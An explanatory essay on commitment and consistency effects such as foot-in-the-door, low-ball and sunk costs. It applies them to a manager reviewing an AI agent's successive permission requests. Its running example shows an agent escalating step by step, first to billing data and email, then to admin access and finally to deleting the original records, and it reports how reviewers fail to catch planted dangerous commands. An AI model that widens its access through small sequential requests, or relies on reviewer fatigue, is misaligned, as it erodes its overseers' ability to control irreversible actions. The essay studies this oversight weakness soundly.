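# Commitment and consistency effects on people who approve changes in sequence

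## What a reviewer of successive amendments does, and how to read the experiments

Commitment and consistency effects are changes in a person's judgement caused by their own earlier choices. For example, someone who has agreed to a small request may accept a larger one that a newcomer would refuse, and someone who has put money into a project may keep paying for it after the reasons for doing so no longer hold. Social psychologists began testing these effects in the 1950s and 1960s, and economists and management researchers took them up later. Nearly all of the experiments concern people dealing with other people or with their own past spending. The question now is whether the effects also occur in people who supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own and stop to ask for permission.

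Suppose that a manager asks an agent to reorganise a company's customer records, which sit in three overlapping lists. The agent proposes to copy the lists, merge the duplicates in the copy and hand over the result for inspection. The manager approves. Over the next two days five amendments arrive, an amendment being a proposed change to a plan that the reviewer has already approved:

1. The agent asks to read the billing records, because names alone do not settle which entries are duplicates.
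2. It asks to read the support team's email, to find customers whose billing details are out of date.
3. It asks to write its corrections into the live database, so that the sales team need not wait for the copy.
4. It asks for an administrator's account, because its present account cannot change some of the tables.
5. It asks to delete the three original lists, which no longer match the live database.

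Every request comes with a sensible reason and goes only a little further than the one before. But by the fifth amendment, the plan no longer leaves everything recoverable, as the original did. The record of approvals cannot show whether the manager would have refused the whole package on the first day.

The commitment effect is the difference between how a person judges a proposal after earlier approvals and how a comparable person judges it fresh, on the same facts. To measure it at the fifth amendment, a researcher compares managers who approved the plan and the first four changes with fresh reviewers, who approved none of them. Both groups must see the same file, including the changes already in force, because a fresh reviewer who saw only the original plan and the request to delete would be judging a much larger change. The two groups must also be alike. The more cautious managers may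 have dropped out before the fifth amendment, so a company that compared its remaining approvers with outsiders would partly be measuring temperament. Experimenters deal with this by assigning people to the groups at random and including those who refuse an early step in the analysis.

A high approval rate does not show a commitment effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to take a single action. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% too. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do not approve everything.

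The company has better evidence of poor review. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, one permission request in each session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic published these figures in support of an automated check that now replaces most such requests, but the decline is steep. Either a commitment effect or boredom could produce a decline like this, though the planted command was not a further step in something the tester had agreed to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A tired reviewer has not read the amendment properly, while a committed reviewer may have read it with care and judged it leniently. Fewer interruptions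 should help a tired reviewer but might not help a committed one. An experiment could separate the two effects by having the comparison group approve just as many unrelated requests beforehand.

### When carrying on is reasonable

Committed reviewers can differ from fresh ones without making a mistake, because earlier decisions can carry information. Baliga and Ely (2011) showed this with a simple model in *Mnemonomics*. An investor forecasts that a project will be worth X, pays a cost c₁ to start it, and later learns the cost c₂ of finishing. An investor who still remembers X should finish whenever c₂ is no greater than X. That investor has a sunk-cost bias if c₁, which is already spent, still predicts which projects get finished among those with the same X.

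If the investor forgets X but remembers c₁, it is reasonable to let past spending count, because it is evidence about the forecast. A project that cost 20 million to start must have had a forecast above 20 million, or nobody sensible would have started it, so paying another 15 million to finish it looks sound. If starting cost only 2 million, the forecast might have been 5 million, and 15 million could be far too much. The same reasoning applies to a new executive who inherits a project without knowing why it was started.

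Baliga and Ely also tested this in an experiment. When participants had all the figures in front of them, they were less likely to finish projects that had been expensive to start, the opposite of the usual sunk-cost bias. When they had to remember the project's value, they were roughly 20 to 30 percent more likely to finish after a large starting cost than after a small one. Baliga and Ely also warn that field data can suggest bias even when everyone involved is perfectly rational, because firms begin expensive projects only when the forecasts are good, and so finish them more often.

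For the manager with the customer records, an earlier approval is therefore some evidence, but only about what the manager checked before giving it. If the manager checked the backups before approving the third amendment and has since forgotten the details, that approval is some reason to think the backups exist. Permission to read billing records is very little evidence about whether deleting the originals is safe.

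Stopping midway can also do harm. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, list information, reputation, and limits on money and time as rational grounds for letting past spending affect a decision. After the third amendment the live database is half corrected, and abandoning the work would leave the sales team with records that match neither the old lists nor the new ones. A fresh reviewer with the full file would also weigh that harm, so it is not part of the commitment effect. Reputation is harder to equalise between the two reviewers, because only the one who gave the earlier approvals can look foolish by reversing them.

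A more recent argument concerns people who have no settled preference. *Choices without preferences* (Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie, 2025) argues that rational people may be unable to rank some options, and that keeping to an earlier choice is then a coherent policy. The policy also spares an organisation the costs and confusion of flip-flopping, as described in IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025). A manager who cannot say how much customer privacy to trade for tidier records might reasonably stay with whatever was decided on Monday. This defence applies to close calls, but not to an amendment that the same manager would plainly refuse if seeing it for the first time.

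### Explanations that recur

One of several explanations researchers have offered for why earlier choices sway later ones is self-perception, the psychologist Daryl Bem's idea that people infer their own attitudes from what they have done. Bem wrote in 1972 that people whose inner cues are weak are in much the same position as an outside observer (quoted in Greenwald, 1975, *On the Inconclusiveness of "Crucial" Cognitive Tests of Dissonance Versus Self-Perception Theories*). In this account, the manager notices four approvals in a row and concludes, "I must trust this agent."

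Self-justification means defending an earlier choice to avoid admitting that it was wrong. The idea draws on Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) defines dissonance as an unpleasant state that comes from holding inconsistent thoughts and that people try to relieve. Refusing the fifth amendment might suggest to a reviewer that approving the fourth was careless, and approving the fifth avoids that thought. The best-known result of this kind is Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, in which business students put more money into a failing option when they felt responsible for having chosen it.

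People may also want to look consistent to others. In an experiment in *Consistency as a Signal of Skills*, Falk and Zimmermann (2017) found that consistency was associated with skill and that others valued it for that reason, which gave people a motive to act consistently. People may also want to be consistent without an audience. In *Information Processing and Commitment*, Falk and Zimmermann (2018) found that writing down a first estimate made people's final beliefs less accurate once new information arrived, and they attributed this to an internal desire for consistency.

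People also dislike loss or waste. Arkes and Blumer (1985) argued in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* that people carry on to avoid admitting that the earlier money was wasted. They connect this with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk. In that theory, a further loss hurts less once a person is already well behind, while a sure loss hurts disproportionately. Continuing leaves a chance of avoiding the sure loss that comes with stopping.

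These accounts overlap and have been hard to tell apart by experiment. In the early 1970s two research teams tried to test dissonance theory against self-perception theory by reminding some students of their original opinion when they wrote an essay against it. Dissonance theory supposedly predicted that the reminder would increase the change of opinion, and self-perception theory that it would reduce it. One team's results favoured self-perception and the other's favoured dissonance. Greenwald then showed that each theory could also yield the other's prediction. A dissonance theorist could say that a freshly recalled opinion resists change, and a self-perception theorist could say that acting against a clearly stated opinion is especially strong evidence of a person's attitude. An experiment can therefore show that a commitment effect exists without showing what causes it.

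Changing the reviewer is a more promising test. A colleague who takes over at the fifth amendment has no earlier approvals to justify or to infer their own attitudes from, but stopping the project would still waste two days of work. If the effect disappears after the handover, the prospect of wasting that work is unlikely to be the cause on its own.

### Reading the size of an effect

Studies of commitment report their results on several scales. In a hypothetical experiment with 200 managers split at random, 60 of the 100 who approved the earlier steps approve the fifth amendment, compared with 40 of the 100 fresh reviewers.

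| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in percentages | 60% − 40% | 20 points |
| Odds ratio | (60 ÷ 40) ÷ (40 ÷ 60) | 2.25 |
| Correlation, r | (60 × 60 − 40 × 40) ÷ (100 × 100) | 0.20 |
| Standardised difference, d | 2r ÷ √(1 − r²) | about 0.41 |

The difference in percentages is the easiest to use, and here it is 20 more approvals for every 100 managers. The odds ratio compares approvals per refusal in the two groups, and a value of 1 means no effect. The odds ratio of 2.25 here is easy to misread as meaning that committed managers are 2.25 times as likely to approve, when they are 1.5 times as likely. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation. An r of 0.20 can look negligible, but here it means one extra approval in every five cases.

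The standardised difference (d) suits ratings best. If committed managers rated the amendment's safety at 58 out of 100 on average and fresh reviewers at 50, with a standard deviation (the typical spread of individual ratings) of 20, d would be 8 ÷ 20, or 0.4. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average committed manager would rate the amendment higher than about two thirds of the fresh reviewers. Hedges' g is the same measure with a correction for small samples. For comparison, Vaidis and colleagues cite two surveys in which the typical effect in social psychology was 0.43 and 0.30.

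Any such figure needs its margin of error. With 100 managers in each group, the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from about 6 to 34 points. With 10 in each group and the same percentages, it runs from about −23 to 63 points, so we would learn almost nothing from the study.

### What a replication can settle

Small studies are more misleading when journals prefer positive results, a preference called publication bias. Only a very large gap stands out from chance in a small sample, so the published effects are inflated. In preregistration, researchers file their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data, so that they cannot later pick whichever analysis happened to work. In a registered report, a journal's reviewers accept the study's methods before anyone collects the data, and the journal publishes the paper whatever the result.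 A direct replication repeats an earlier study's procedure as closely as possible.

Research on cognitive dissonance shows how much these safeguards can matter. In a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, students who opposed a campus alcohol ban wrote in favour of one. Those reminded that they were free to decline shifted their opinions more than those told to write. The effect was very large (d = 2.40), with 10 students in each group. Across many experiments of this type, the average effect was 0.81 in one later meta-analysis and 0.51 in another.

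Vaidis and colleagues repeated the experiment in 39 laboratories with 4,898 recruits. They called it a constructive replication because they kept the core of the design but changed some details, most often asking for arguments in favour of higher tuition fees. It was also a registered report, which the journal had already accepted in principle when Keil (2021), in *Call for contributions*, invited more laboratories to join before data collection began. Students in the free-choice group felt freer to refuse, but their opinions ended up no different from those of students who were told to write (d = −0.03, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.04). Writing the essay moved opinion by a modest 0.26 compared with writing on a neutral subject. Dissonance could explain that shift, but the students may instead have persuaded themselves while thinking up arguments.

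Critics replied that the students who were told to write still felt moderately free, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered that participants in that condition had reported feeling even freer in nine earlier studies, which still counted as support for the theory. They also tabulated about a hundred earlier experiments of this type, going back to 1967. None was preregistered, and most had fewer than 20 people per condition. They do not claim to have refuted dissonance theory, because they tested only one of the procedures used to study it. But the largest test so far found no detectable effect of free choice, which was supposed to be what made people defend what they had done.

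## A small request followed by a larger one: the foot-in-the-door experiments

In the foot-in-the-door effect, people agree to a large request more often if they have first received a small one. The Stanford psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser named the effect in their 1966 paper *Compliance Without Pressure*, which reported two experiments. Their design resembles the comparison between committed and fresh reviewers, because they randomly chose who would get the small request and then made the same large request to everyone. However, they measured willingness to do a stranger a favour, not judgement about whether a plan is safe.

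### The soap survey and the lawn sign

In the first experiment, Freedman and Fraser telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, on behalf of a consumer group. The large request was to let five or six men into the house for about two hours to go through the cupboards and list every household product. One group heard this request with no earlier contact. Another had answered a few questions about their household soaps some days before.

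The women who had answered the questions might have agreed to the larger request only because they now knew the caller. To check this, Freedman and Fraser added two groups who also received an earlier call. Women in one group agreed to answer the questions, but the caller said he was only lining up respondents and did not ask them. In the other group, the caller only described the organisation.

| Earlier contact | Agreed to the home survey | Percentage |
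|---|---|---|
| Answered the soap questions | 19 of 36 | 52.8% |
| Agreed to answer, but heard no questions | 12 of 36 | 33.3% |
| Heard about the organisation | 10 of 36 | 27.8% |
| None | 8 of 36 | 22.2% |

Women who had answered the questions were 31 percentage points more likely to agree to the larger request than women with no earlier contact, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9 to 52 points. Familiarity explains little of this, since hearing about the organisation added only 6 points. It is less clear whether the women had to answer the questions or only agree to answer them for the effect to occur. Agreement with the larger request was 19 points higher among those who answered than among those who only agreed to, but the interval runs from about −3 to 42.

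This uncertainty matters for the manager with the customer records, who approves each amendment and leaves the work to the agent. Of the four groups, the one that agreed to the small request and then did nothing is the closest match. Its compliance rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of the women with no earlier call, a difference that could easily be chance. The low-ball experiments, in which people agree before they learn everything the request involves, test the effect of agreement alone more directly.

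In the second experiment, Freedman and Fraser went door to door asking residents to allow a sign in the front yard urging drivers to be careful. The sign was big enough to block the view of the house. Two weeks earlier, a different person had visited most of these residents with a much smaller request. Some were asked to display a small sign and others to sign a petition, and the subject was either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. The table shows how many agreed to the large sign.

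| Small request | About safe driving | About keeping California beautiful |
|---|---|---|
| Display a small sign | 19 of 25 (76.0%) | 10 of 21 (47.6%) |
| Sign a petition | 11 of 23 (47.8%) | 9 of 19 (47.4%) |

Only 4 of the 24 residents with no earlier visit agreed (16.7%). The effect was largest when the small request matched the large one in subject and task, but even residents first asked to sign a petition about an unrelated cause agreed at nearly three times the rate of the controls. The groups are very small, and two fewer acceptances among the 19 people in the bottom right cell would lower its rate by more than 10 points. The interval for that cell's lead over the controls runs from about 4 to 58 points. The experiment also had no group that received a first visit without a request, so it cannot separate the effect of the request from the effect of the visit.

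Freedman and Fraser kept people who refused the small request in their counts, which avoids selection bias. Suppose that 30 of every 100 people would agree to the large request whatever came before it, and that 60 would agree to the small one, including all of those 30. A researcher who followed up only the 60 would find 50% agreement, against 30% among the controls, and would report a 20-point effect that did not exist. Keeping the refusers in the counts probably also dilutes any real effect, because they had no earlier agreement to be consistent with.

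Some later accounts misreport how many people agreed to the small request. Macmillan Learning, a textbook publisher, notes on its community site that some say nearly everyone agreed in the lawn-sign experiment. The 1966 paper gives no such figure. It reports only that agreement was about the same across the groups and that the second visit went ahead regardless of the first answer. Dolinski (2016), in *Techniques of Social Influence*, writes that the "vast majority" of the women agreed to the soap questions, which the original paper does not support either. Selection is less of a concern in a 1974 experiment by Patricia Pliner and colleagues, which Dolinski also describes, because nobody refused the small request. The researchers asked residents of a small town to wear a sticker supporting the fight against cancer, and the next day those residents gave more generously to a collection than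 others did.

### A smaller effect in later studies

The original experiments found far larger effects than later ones did. On the r scale, the soap questions had an effect of .32 and the matching small sign an effect of .59. Meta-analyses of the later experiments by Beaman and colleagues (1983), Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), and Fern, Monroe and Avila (1986) found average effects between about .09 and .17. If roughly 30% of people agree to the large request overall, making the small request first adds 8 to 16 agreements for every 100 people asked.

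Beaman and colleagues found that nearly half of the studies showed no effect or a reversed one. The highest of the averages, .17, comes from Dillard and colleagues, who described the effect as small even under optimal conditions. They also found that the procedure needs a prosocial topic, such as a charity or public safety, to work. Most amendments to a business plan, such as an agent's request for an administrator's account, have no such topic, though the manager may still want to help colleagues.

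*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports a direct replication of Freedman and Fraser's work in Poland and Ukraine, carried out in 2003 and again in 2013. In 2003 the small request raised agreement to the larger one in Ukraine but not in Poland. In 2013 it had no significant effect in either country, and agreement in general had fallen. The researchers attribute the pattern to the procedure's closeness to everyday life, which presumably makes the results sensitive to changes in how people live. People may have become less willing to let strangers search their homes, and if hardly anyone will agree to that, a small request beforehand can make little difference.

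These results are evidence against an effect as large as the original one, but they do not rule out the smaller effect in the meta-analyses. If a small request raises agreement from 30% to 45%, an experiment with 36 people per group, as in the soap survey, would produce a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. Getting a significant difference four times in five would take about 160 people per group. For the same reason, a significant result in one country and a non-significant one in the other is weak evidence that Ukrainians and Poles responded differently.

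In the opposite sequence, called door-in-the-face, the requester begins with a large request, which people usually refuse, and then makes a smaller one. This works about as well as foot-in-the-door, though it should backfire if people only wanted to be consistent, because they have just said no. Dillard and colleagues put its average effect at .15. A more recent meta-analysis, *50 year review of the door in the face message strategy* (2025), reports .14 for what people said they would do, across 89 comparisons, and .08 for what they did, across 53.

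The door-in-the-face effect has also held up in a direct replication 45 years after the original experiment. *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that researchers approached 410 people on the University of Cologne campus and found almost the same pattern. The usual explanation is that the smaller second request looks like a concession and people feel they should offer one in return. A series of requests can therefore raise agreement without any desire for consistency, so a rise in agreement alone doesn't establish that commitment is the cause.

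The gap between .14 and .08 also shows that it is easier to promise something than to do it. Freedman and Fraser measured only promises, and never sent the men to search the cupboards or put up the large signs. This may overstate the effect for favours, but it matters less for a reviewer, because the agent can act as soon as the reviewer says yes.

### Who asks, how soon, and for what

Jerry Burger, a psychologist at Santa Clara University, argued in a 1999 review, *The Foot-in-the-Door Compliance Procedure*, that the average effect is small because the effect is strong in some situations and reversed in others, not because it is weak everywhere. In Burger's account, a small request sets off several processes at once. It may change how people see themselves or make them want to act consistently, and both should make them more likely to agree to the larger request. But it may also provoke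 reactance, the resistance people feel when someone presses them. The outcome depends on which processes are stronger, and that depends on the details of the procedure.

Burger therefore sorted the experiments by those details and added up the results in each category. Two categories are especially relevant to amendments. In one, the same person made both requests without a delay, and the second was for a different task. In the other, the second request continued the first, as when a caller asks a few questions and then wants to ask more.

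| Second request | Agreed after a small request | Controls who agreed | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different task, same requester, no delay | 34.4% | 28.4% | 6.0 points | 1.32 |
| Continuation of the first task | 53.3% | 27.9% | 25.4 points | 2.95 |

In the first row, half of the 24 studies found an effect opposite to the predicted one, about what we would expect by chance. The gain in the second row was about four times as large. The controls agreed at almost the same rate in both rows, so the large requests were probably about equally demanding.

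The odds ratios in the table differ from those in Burger's review. The published figures match ratios of percentages, which here would be 34.4 ÷ 28.4 = 1.21 and 53.3 ÷ 27.9 = 1.91. The true odds ratio for the second row is (53.3 ÷ 46.7) ÷ (27.9 ÷ 72.1), or 2.95. Comparing Burger's figures with true odds ratios from other research would make the effect look smaller than it is.

A more serious problem is that Burger pooled raw counts, adding up everyone who agreed across all the studies in a category as if they had taken part in one large experiment. This can create an effect out of nothing. Imagine two studies in which the small request makes no difference:

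- The first uses an easy request that 60% of people accept in both groups. It has 100 people in the small-request group and 20 controls.
- The second uses a hard request that 20% accept in both groups. It has 20 people in the small-request group and 100 controls.

Across the two studies, 64 of the 120 people who first received a small request (53%) agreed to the larger one, compared with 32 of the 120 controls (27%), even though neither study found any difference.

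Few real studies have such unequal groups, so pooling is unlikely to account for the whole 25-point gain. But group sizes do vary in this literature, because researchers often compare several small-request groups with a single control group. Freedman and Fraser's lawn-sign experiment had 88 people in its small-request groups and 24 in its control group. It is safer to calculate the effect within each study and then average the effects. The two rows would still not be a controlled comparison, because the studies that used continuations may have differed from the rest in other ways.

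In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) varied both the timing and the requester in a single experiment. People who had agreed to a small request then received a large one, either immediately or two days later, and from either the same person or someone new. In three of these four conditions, they were more likely to agree than controls who heard only the large request. But when the same person made the large request immediately, 7% agreed, compared with 27% of the controls.

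That is a fall of 20 points, and the odds ratio is about 0.20. Reactance is one possible reason, because a second request that follows immediately makes the first look like a ploy. People may also feel that they have already done their share for this person. Selection is an unlikely explanation, because people who had all said yes once should, if anything, have been more agreeable than the controls. The size of the fall is less certain. If each group had 30 people, for example, the two rates would come from about 2 and 8 acceptances, and the interval would run from roughly 2 to 38 points.

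The meta-analyses seem to contradict this result. Dillard and colleagues found that the effect did not depend on the delay between the requests, and Dolinski reports that Fern and colleagues found the procedure works with one requester or two. But in the experiment by Chartrand and colleagues, an immediate second request reduced compliance only when it came from the same person. A meta-analysis that sorts studies by delay alone, or by requester alone, groups that condition with others in which the procedure works, so it can easily miss the effect of combining the two.

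An immediate second request from the same person can still succeed. Peter Reingen (1978) asked students on a university campus to donate to an organisation that fights heart disease. Dolinski writes that Reingen was much more successful when the students had answered a few survey questions about the organisation earlier in the same conversation. The donation was a new task, but it served the cause they had just been discussing.

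Jacob Hornik and Tamar Zaig (1991) studied telephone surveys about subjects that many people prefer to keep private, such as income or pornography. According to Dolinski, asking personal but less invasive questions first raised people's willingness to answer the sensitive ones by a double-digit percentage. Among foot-in-the-door studies, this is one of the closest parallels to a series of amendments, since each question goes a little further than the last. Ferguson and others (2024) have since studied gradual changes in other people's work, which is even closer to what a reviewer does.

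All five of the manager's amendments come from the same agent, and some might arrive within minutes of each other. If each were a request for a separate favour, we would expect from these experiments a weak effect or even a backlash. But the amendments continue a plan the manager has already accepted, and the effect has been strongest for continuations. It is not always obvious whether an amendment is a continuation or a separate request. Reading the support team's email to correct billing details looks like part of the same job, while a request for an administrator's account may seem to the manager like a new demand.

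Part of the advantage that a continuation has over a new request may also be reasonable. Unlike a newcomer, someone who has answered five questions knows that the caller is polite and the questions are quick. The earlier step provides information, as with the forgotten forecasts in Baliga and Ely's model. Most foot-in-the-door experiments did not give the control group that information, so their results may overstate the commitment effect.

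### Whether self-perception explains the results

Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree to a small request come to see themselves as "the kind of person who does this sort of thing". Bem later developed the same idea into self-perception theory, which, according to Dolinski, is the explanation researchers cite most often. The theory fits the lawn-sign experiment well. The second visitor was a stranger with no apparent connection to the first, so the residents owed that visitor nothing. The second visit also came two weeks after the first, by which time a passing mood would have faded, but a change in how the residents saw themselves might have lasted.

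The theory also predicts that payment will weaken the effect. A person who answers questions for money can explain the decision by the money and need not conclude anything about their own character. Miron Zuckerman, Michele Lazzaro and Diane Waldgeir tested this in 1979. They telephoned people and asked them to take part in a five-minute discussion of pedestrian safety, offering half of them $1.50. Payment undermined the effect. The meta-analysis by Dillard and colleagues also found that the effect depended on whether the first request came with an incentive. But a simpler explanation is that people paid for the first task expected money for the second and were put off when nobody offered any.

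Dolinski's experiment, published in 2000, showed that the foot-in-the-door effect can occur even when people fail at the first task. A young man stopped pedestrians in a Polish city and asked the way to Zubrzyckiego Street, which does not exist there. They thought for a moment and said they did not know. About 100 metres further on, a young woman with a heavy bag asked them to watch it for a few minutes while she visited a friend on the fifth floor. Of those who had tried to give directions, 58% agreed, compared with 34% in the control group.

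Self-justification and sunk costs are poor explanations for the increase, because the pedestrians had no earlier decision to defend and had invested nothing. They may have concluded that they were helpful people. But a brief, friendly exchange with a stranger could also have put them in a good mood, which would have lasted the 100 metres to the second encounter.

Comello, Myrick and Raphiou, in *A health fundraising experiment using the "foot-in-the-door" technique*, looked directly for the change in self-image. They ran their experiment as a real fundraiser for a cancer-awareness organisation and found that the technique led people to think of themselves as supporters of cancer awareness. This is better evidence for the self-image explanation than a higher rate of agreement, which several theories could explain.

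Other results are harder to reconcile with self-perception theory. People should learn more about themselves from a demanding first task than from a trivial one, so the demanding task should produce a larger effect. Dillard and colleagues did not find this relationship, and they concluded that the theory was seriously flawed as an account of the procedure. The backlash in the experiment by Chartrand and colleagues is also hard to explain. People who have just done a favour should see themselves as helpful whoever asks next, yet they became much less willing than the controls when the same person asked again. Self-perception may still have had some effect, but a stronger influence outweighed it.

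The wider evidence for Bem's theory has weakened too. Dolinski suggests that the most persuasive support may be a 1988 experiment by Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Sabine Stepper. People who held a pencil between their teeth, which produces something like a smile, found cartoons funnier than people who held it with their lips. They seemed to infer their amusement from their own faces. In 2016, 17 laboratories repeated the experiment in a registered report and found almost no difference on average. This removes one of the best-known demonstrations that people learn about themselves from their behaviour, though it does not refute the idea.

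People also differ in how much they care about consistency, which psychologists measure with a preference-for-consistency questionnaire. Guadagno, Asher and colleagues (2001), in *When Saying Yes Leads to Saying No*, used it in two studies of undergraduates. Earlier research had shown that people tend to resist when the second request comes too soon. In the first study, with 102 students, a strong preference for consistency overcame this resistance only when the experimenters reminded students of the help they had already given. The second study, with 178 students, found the same thing, and also found that the reminder made students with a weak preference for consistency less likely to agree to the second request than they would have been without a first one.

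A self-perception account could explain why people respond differently by adding that only some people care whether they live up to their self-image. But opposite responses partly cancel out in an average. If half of a group becomes 15 percentage points more likely to agree and the other half 10 points less likely, the average gain is only 2.5 points, and an experiment of ordinary size would probably report no effect. This could be one reason so many foot-in-the-door studies found nothing. The evidence is limited because researchers can't randomly assign people a preference for consistency, and a related trait might explain the difference.

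The reminder is easier to control. A screen that lists the manager's four earlier approvals next to the fifth amendment would draw attention to past agreement in much the same way. If the result from Guadagno and colleagues carries over, the list would make a manager who values consistency more likely to approve and might make one who values it less more likely to refuse.

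## Agreeing first and learning the full cost afterwards: the low-ball experiments

In the low-ball procedure, someone agrees to a request and then learns that its terms are worse than the requester said. The name comes from sales. A customer and a salesperson agree on the price of a car, the salesperson then claims to discover that the dealer would lose money and asks for $500 more, and the customer often buys the car anyway. Isenberg and Brauer (2022) group the procedure with foot-in-the-door, in which a small request is followed by a separate, larger one, and people often finish the first before they hear the second. In the low-ball procedure, people instead agree to the target request at the start, and only its terms get worse.

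An amendment that raises the cost or risk of an approved plan has the same structure as a low-ball offer. The manager with the customer records approved a merge in a copy, and learned two amendments later that the agent wanted to write to the live database. The goal was the same, but more could go wrong. The low-ball experiments also come close to comparing committed reviewers with fresh ones, because both groups decide on the same final terms, which the controls hear at the start.

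### Signing up for a seven o'clock start

Robert Cialdini, John Cacioppo, Rodney Bassett and John Miller published the first experiments in 1978, after watching how car salespeople worked. They invited university students to take part in a psychology study. They told the control group immediately that the study began at 7 a.m. They first asked the other students whether they would take part, then told those who agreed the starting time and let them change their minds.

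| Group | Agreed to come at 7 a.m. | Turned up |
|---|---|---|
| Low-ball | 19 of 34 (56%) | 18 of 34 (53%) |
| Controls | 9 of 29 (31%) | 7 of 29 (24%) |

The agreement rates come from Dolinski, and the counts of students who turned up come from *The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015). Turnout differed by 29 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 6 to 52). All but one of the low-ball students who agreed then turned up, so a wish to end an awkward conversation might explain why they agreed but not why they came.

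In the second experiment, the researchers asked students in a dormitory to display charity posters in their rooms. The controls knew from the start that they would have to fetch the posters from the ground floor within the hour. The others agreed before the experimenter looked in his bag and found that he had run out. Six of the 10 students in the low-ball group complied, compared with 2 of the 10 controls. With groups this small, chance could easily account for the difference.

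In the third experiment, the researchers removed a benefit instead of adding a drawback. Students chose between two studies, A and B. B was slightly more attractive, but A was worth two course credits and B only one, and 81% chose A. The researchers then said there had been a mistake and both studies were worth one credit. Of the 48 students, 29 (60%) still chose A. Among 48 controls who knew from the start that the credits were equal, 15 (31%) chose it. About three quarters of the students who had chosen A for two credits still wanted it for one.

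### The part played by free choice

In another version of the third experiment, the researchers pressed students hard to choose A. When the extra credit disappeared, only 41% of these students stayed with A. Cialdini and colleagues explained the difference with the psychologist Charles Kiesler's idea of commitment, in which people who believe they chose a course freely feel bound to continue it even when conditions change. Students who had chosen A under pressure could blame the researcher for the choice and drop it.

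According to Burger and Caputo, the procedure works only when people are free to refuse the first offer. The figures support a weaker conclusion, that pressure may have removed the effect or only reduced it. If the pressured group also had 48 students, its rate was 10 points above that of the controls, with an interval from about −9 to 29. Vaidis and colleagues also varied free choice in their large replication and found that it made no detectable difference to opinions. They measured attitudes rather than whether people kept an agreement, so their result does not contradict the one from 1978, but it is a reason to want a larger test.

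If free choice does matter, a manager who chose the plan from several alternatives should be more committed to it than one who signed it because a director wanted it done.

### Committed to the task or to the person who asked

Cialdini and colleagues thought that people become committed to the action they agreed to perform. Jerry Burger and Richard Petty suggested in 1981 that the commitment is at least partly to the person who asked. In their view, someone who agrees to a request has promised to help the requester, and that promise remains unfulfilled until the requester has been helped.

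To separate the two, Burger and Petty varied who told participants that the credit was withdrawn. They offered students course credit for taking part in an experiment and later told those who had agreed that there would be no credit. In one group, the person who had made the offer announced the change and asked again, and in another group a different person did so. The controls heard from the start that there was no credit.

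| Who announced that there was no credit | Agreed to the first offer | Agreed without credit |
|---|---|---|
| The same person | 13 of 20 (65%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| A different person | 14 of 20 (70%) | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| Controls, who knew from the start | – | 4 of 20 (20%) |

All the percentages include the students who refused the first offer, so selection cannot have produced the difference. The effect vanished when the person changed, even though the experiment was the same one the students had agreed to. A commitment to the task should have preserved it. The gap between the same-person and different-person conditions was 40 points, with an interval from about 13 to 67. However, the interval for the difference between the different-person condition and the controls runs from about −28 to 18 points, so a modest commitment to the task is still possible.

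In another experiment, Burger and Petty varied whether people had already done what they promised. An experimenter from a multiple sclerosis charity asked students in a dormitory to hang a poster on their doors. He gave a poster to some of those who agreed. With the others, he reached into his bag, looked surprised and said he had just given out the last one. Then, 10 to 15 minutes later, he or a colleague knocked again and asked for volunteers to work for the charity that evening.

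Students were more willing than controls to volunteer only if they had not received a poster and the same man came back. These students had never agreed to volunteer, so they could not have been influenced by a commitment to that task, but they still owed the man a favour, unlike those who had received a poster. This fits the backlash in the foot-in-the-door experiment by Chartrand and colleagues, where people who had just done a favour refused the same person's next request.

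Foot-in-the-door seems to depend less than low-balling on who asks, since it worked in Freedman and Fraser's lawn-sign experiment even when a different person made the second request. The two procedures may therefore raise agreement for different reasons, even though both start by getting someone to agree to something.

Dolinski takes a 2002 experiment by Konrad Maj as further support for commitment to the person. A bookshop employee offered exam materials to students at the start of a class. When the price was $20 from the beginning, 34% bought them. Other students heard a price of $15, put their names on a list, and learned near the end of the class that the real price was $20. When the employee apologised and explained that he had confused two products, 62.5% bought the materials. When he merely corrected the price, just under 25% did. Both groups had signed the list, so a commitment to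 buying should have affected both. But the apology also gave an innocent reason for the increase, which may have made the increase look less like a trick.

Commitment to the action explains the choice between studies A and B more easily than commitment to the person does. A student who switched to B after losing the extra credit would still have taken part in a study, and presumably would not have let the researcher down. Yet students stayed with A at nearly twice the rate of the controls.

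Burger and Caputo add a third possibility, self-presentation, in which people worry that backing out will make them look insincere, cheap or lazy. This would also explain why a different requester weakens the effect, since it is less embarrassing to refuse someone who did not hear the promise. In two experiments published in 2003, Burger and Cornelius interrupted some people before they could answer the first request and then told them the higher price. These people accepted it significantly less often than people who had said yes aloud. Macmillan's textbook chapter *14.3 Effects of Others’ Requests* reports that raising the price before people agree lowers compliance. These results fit self-presentation, but saying yes aloud could also strengthen a commitment to the task or to the requester.

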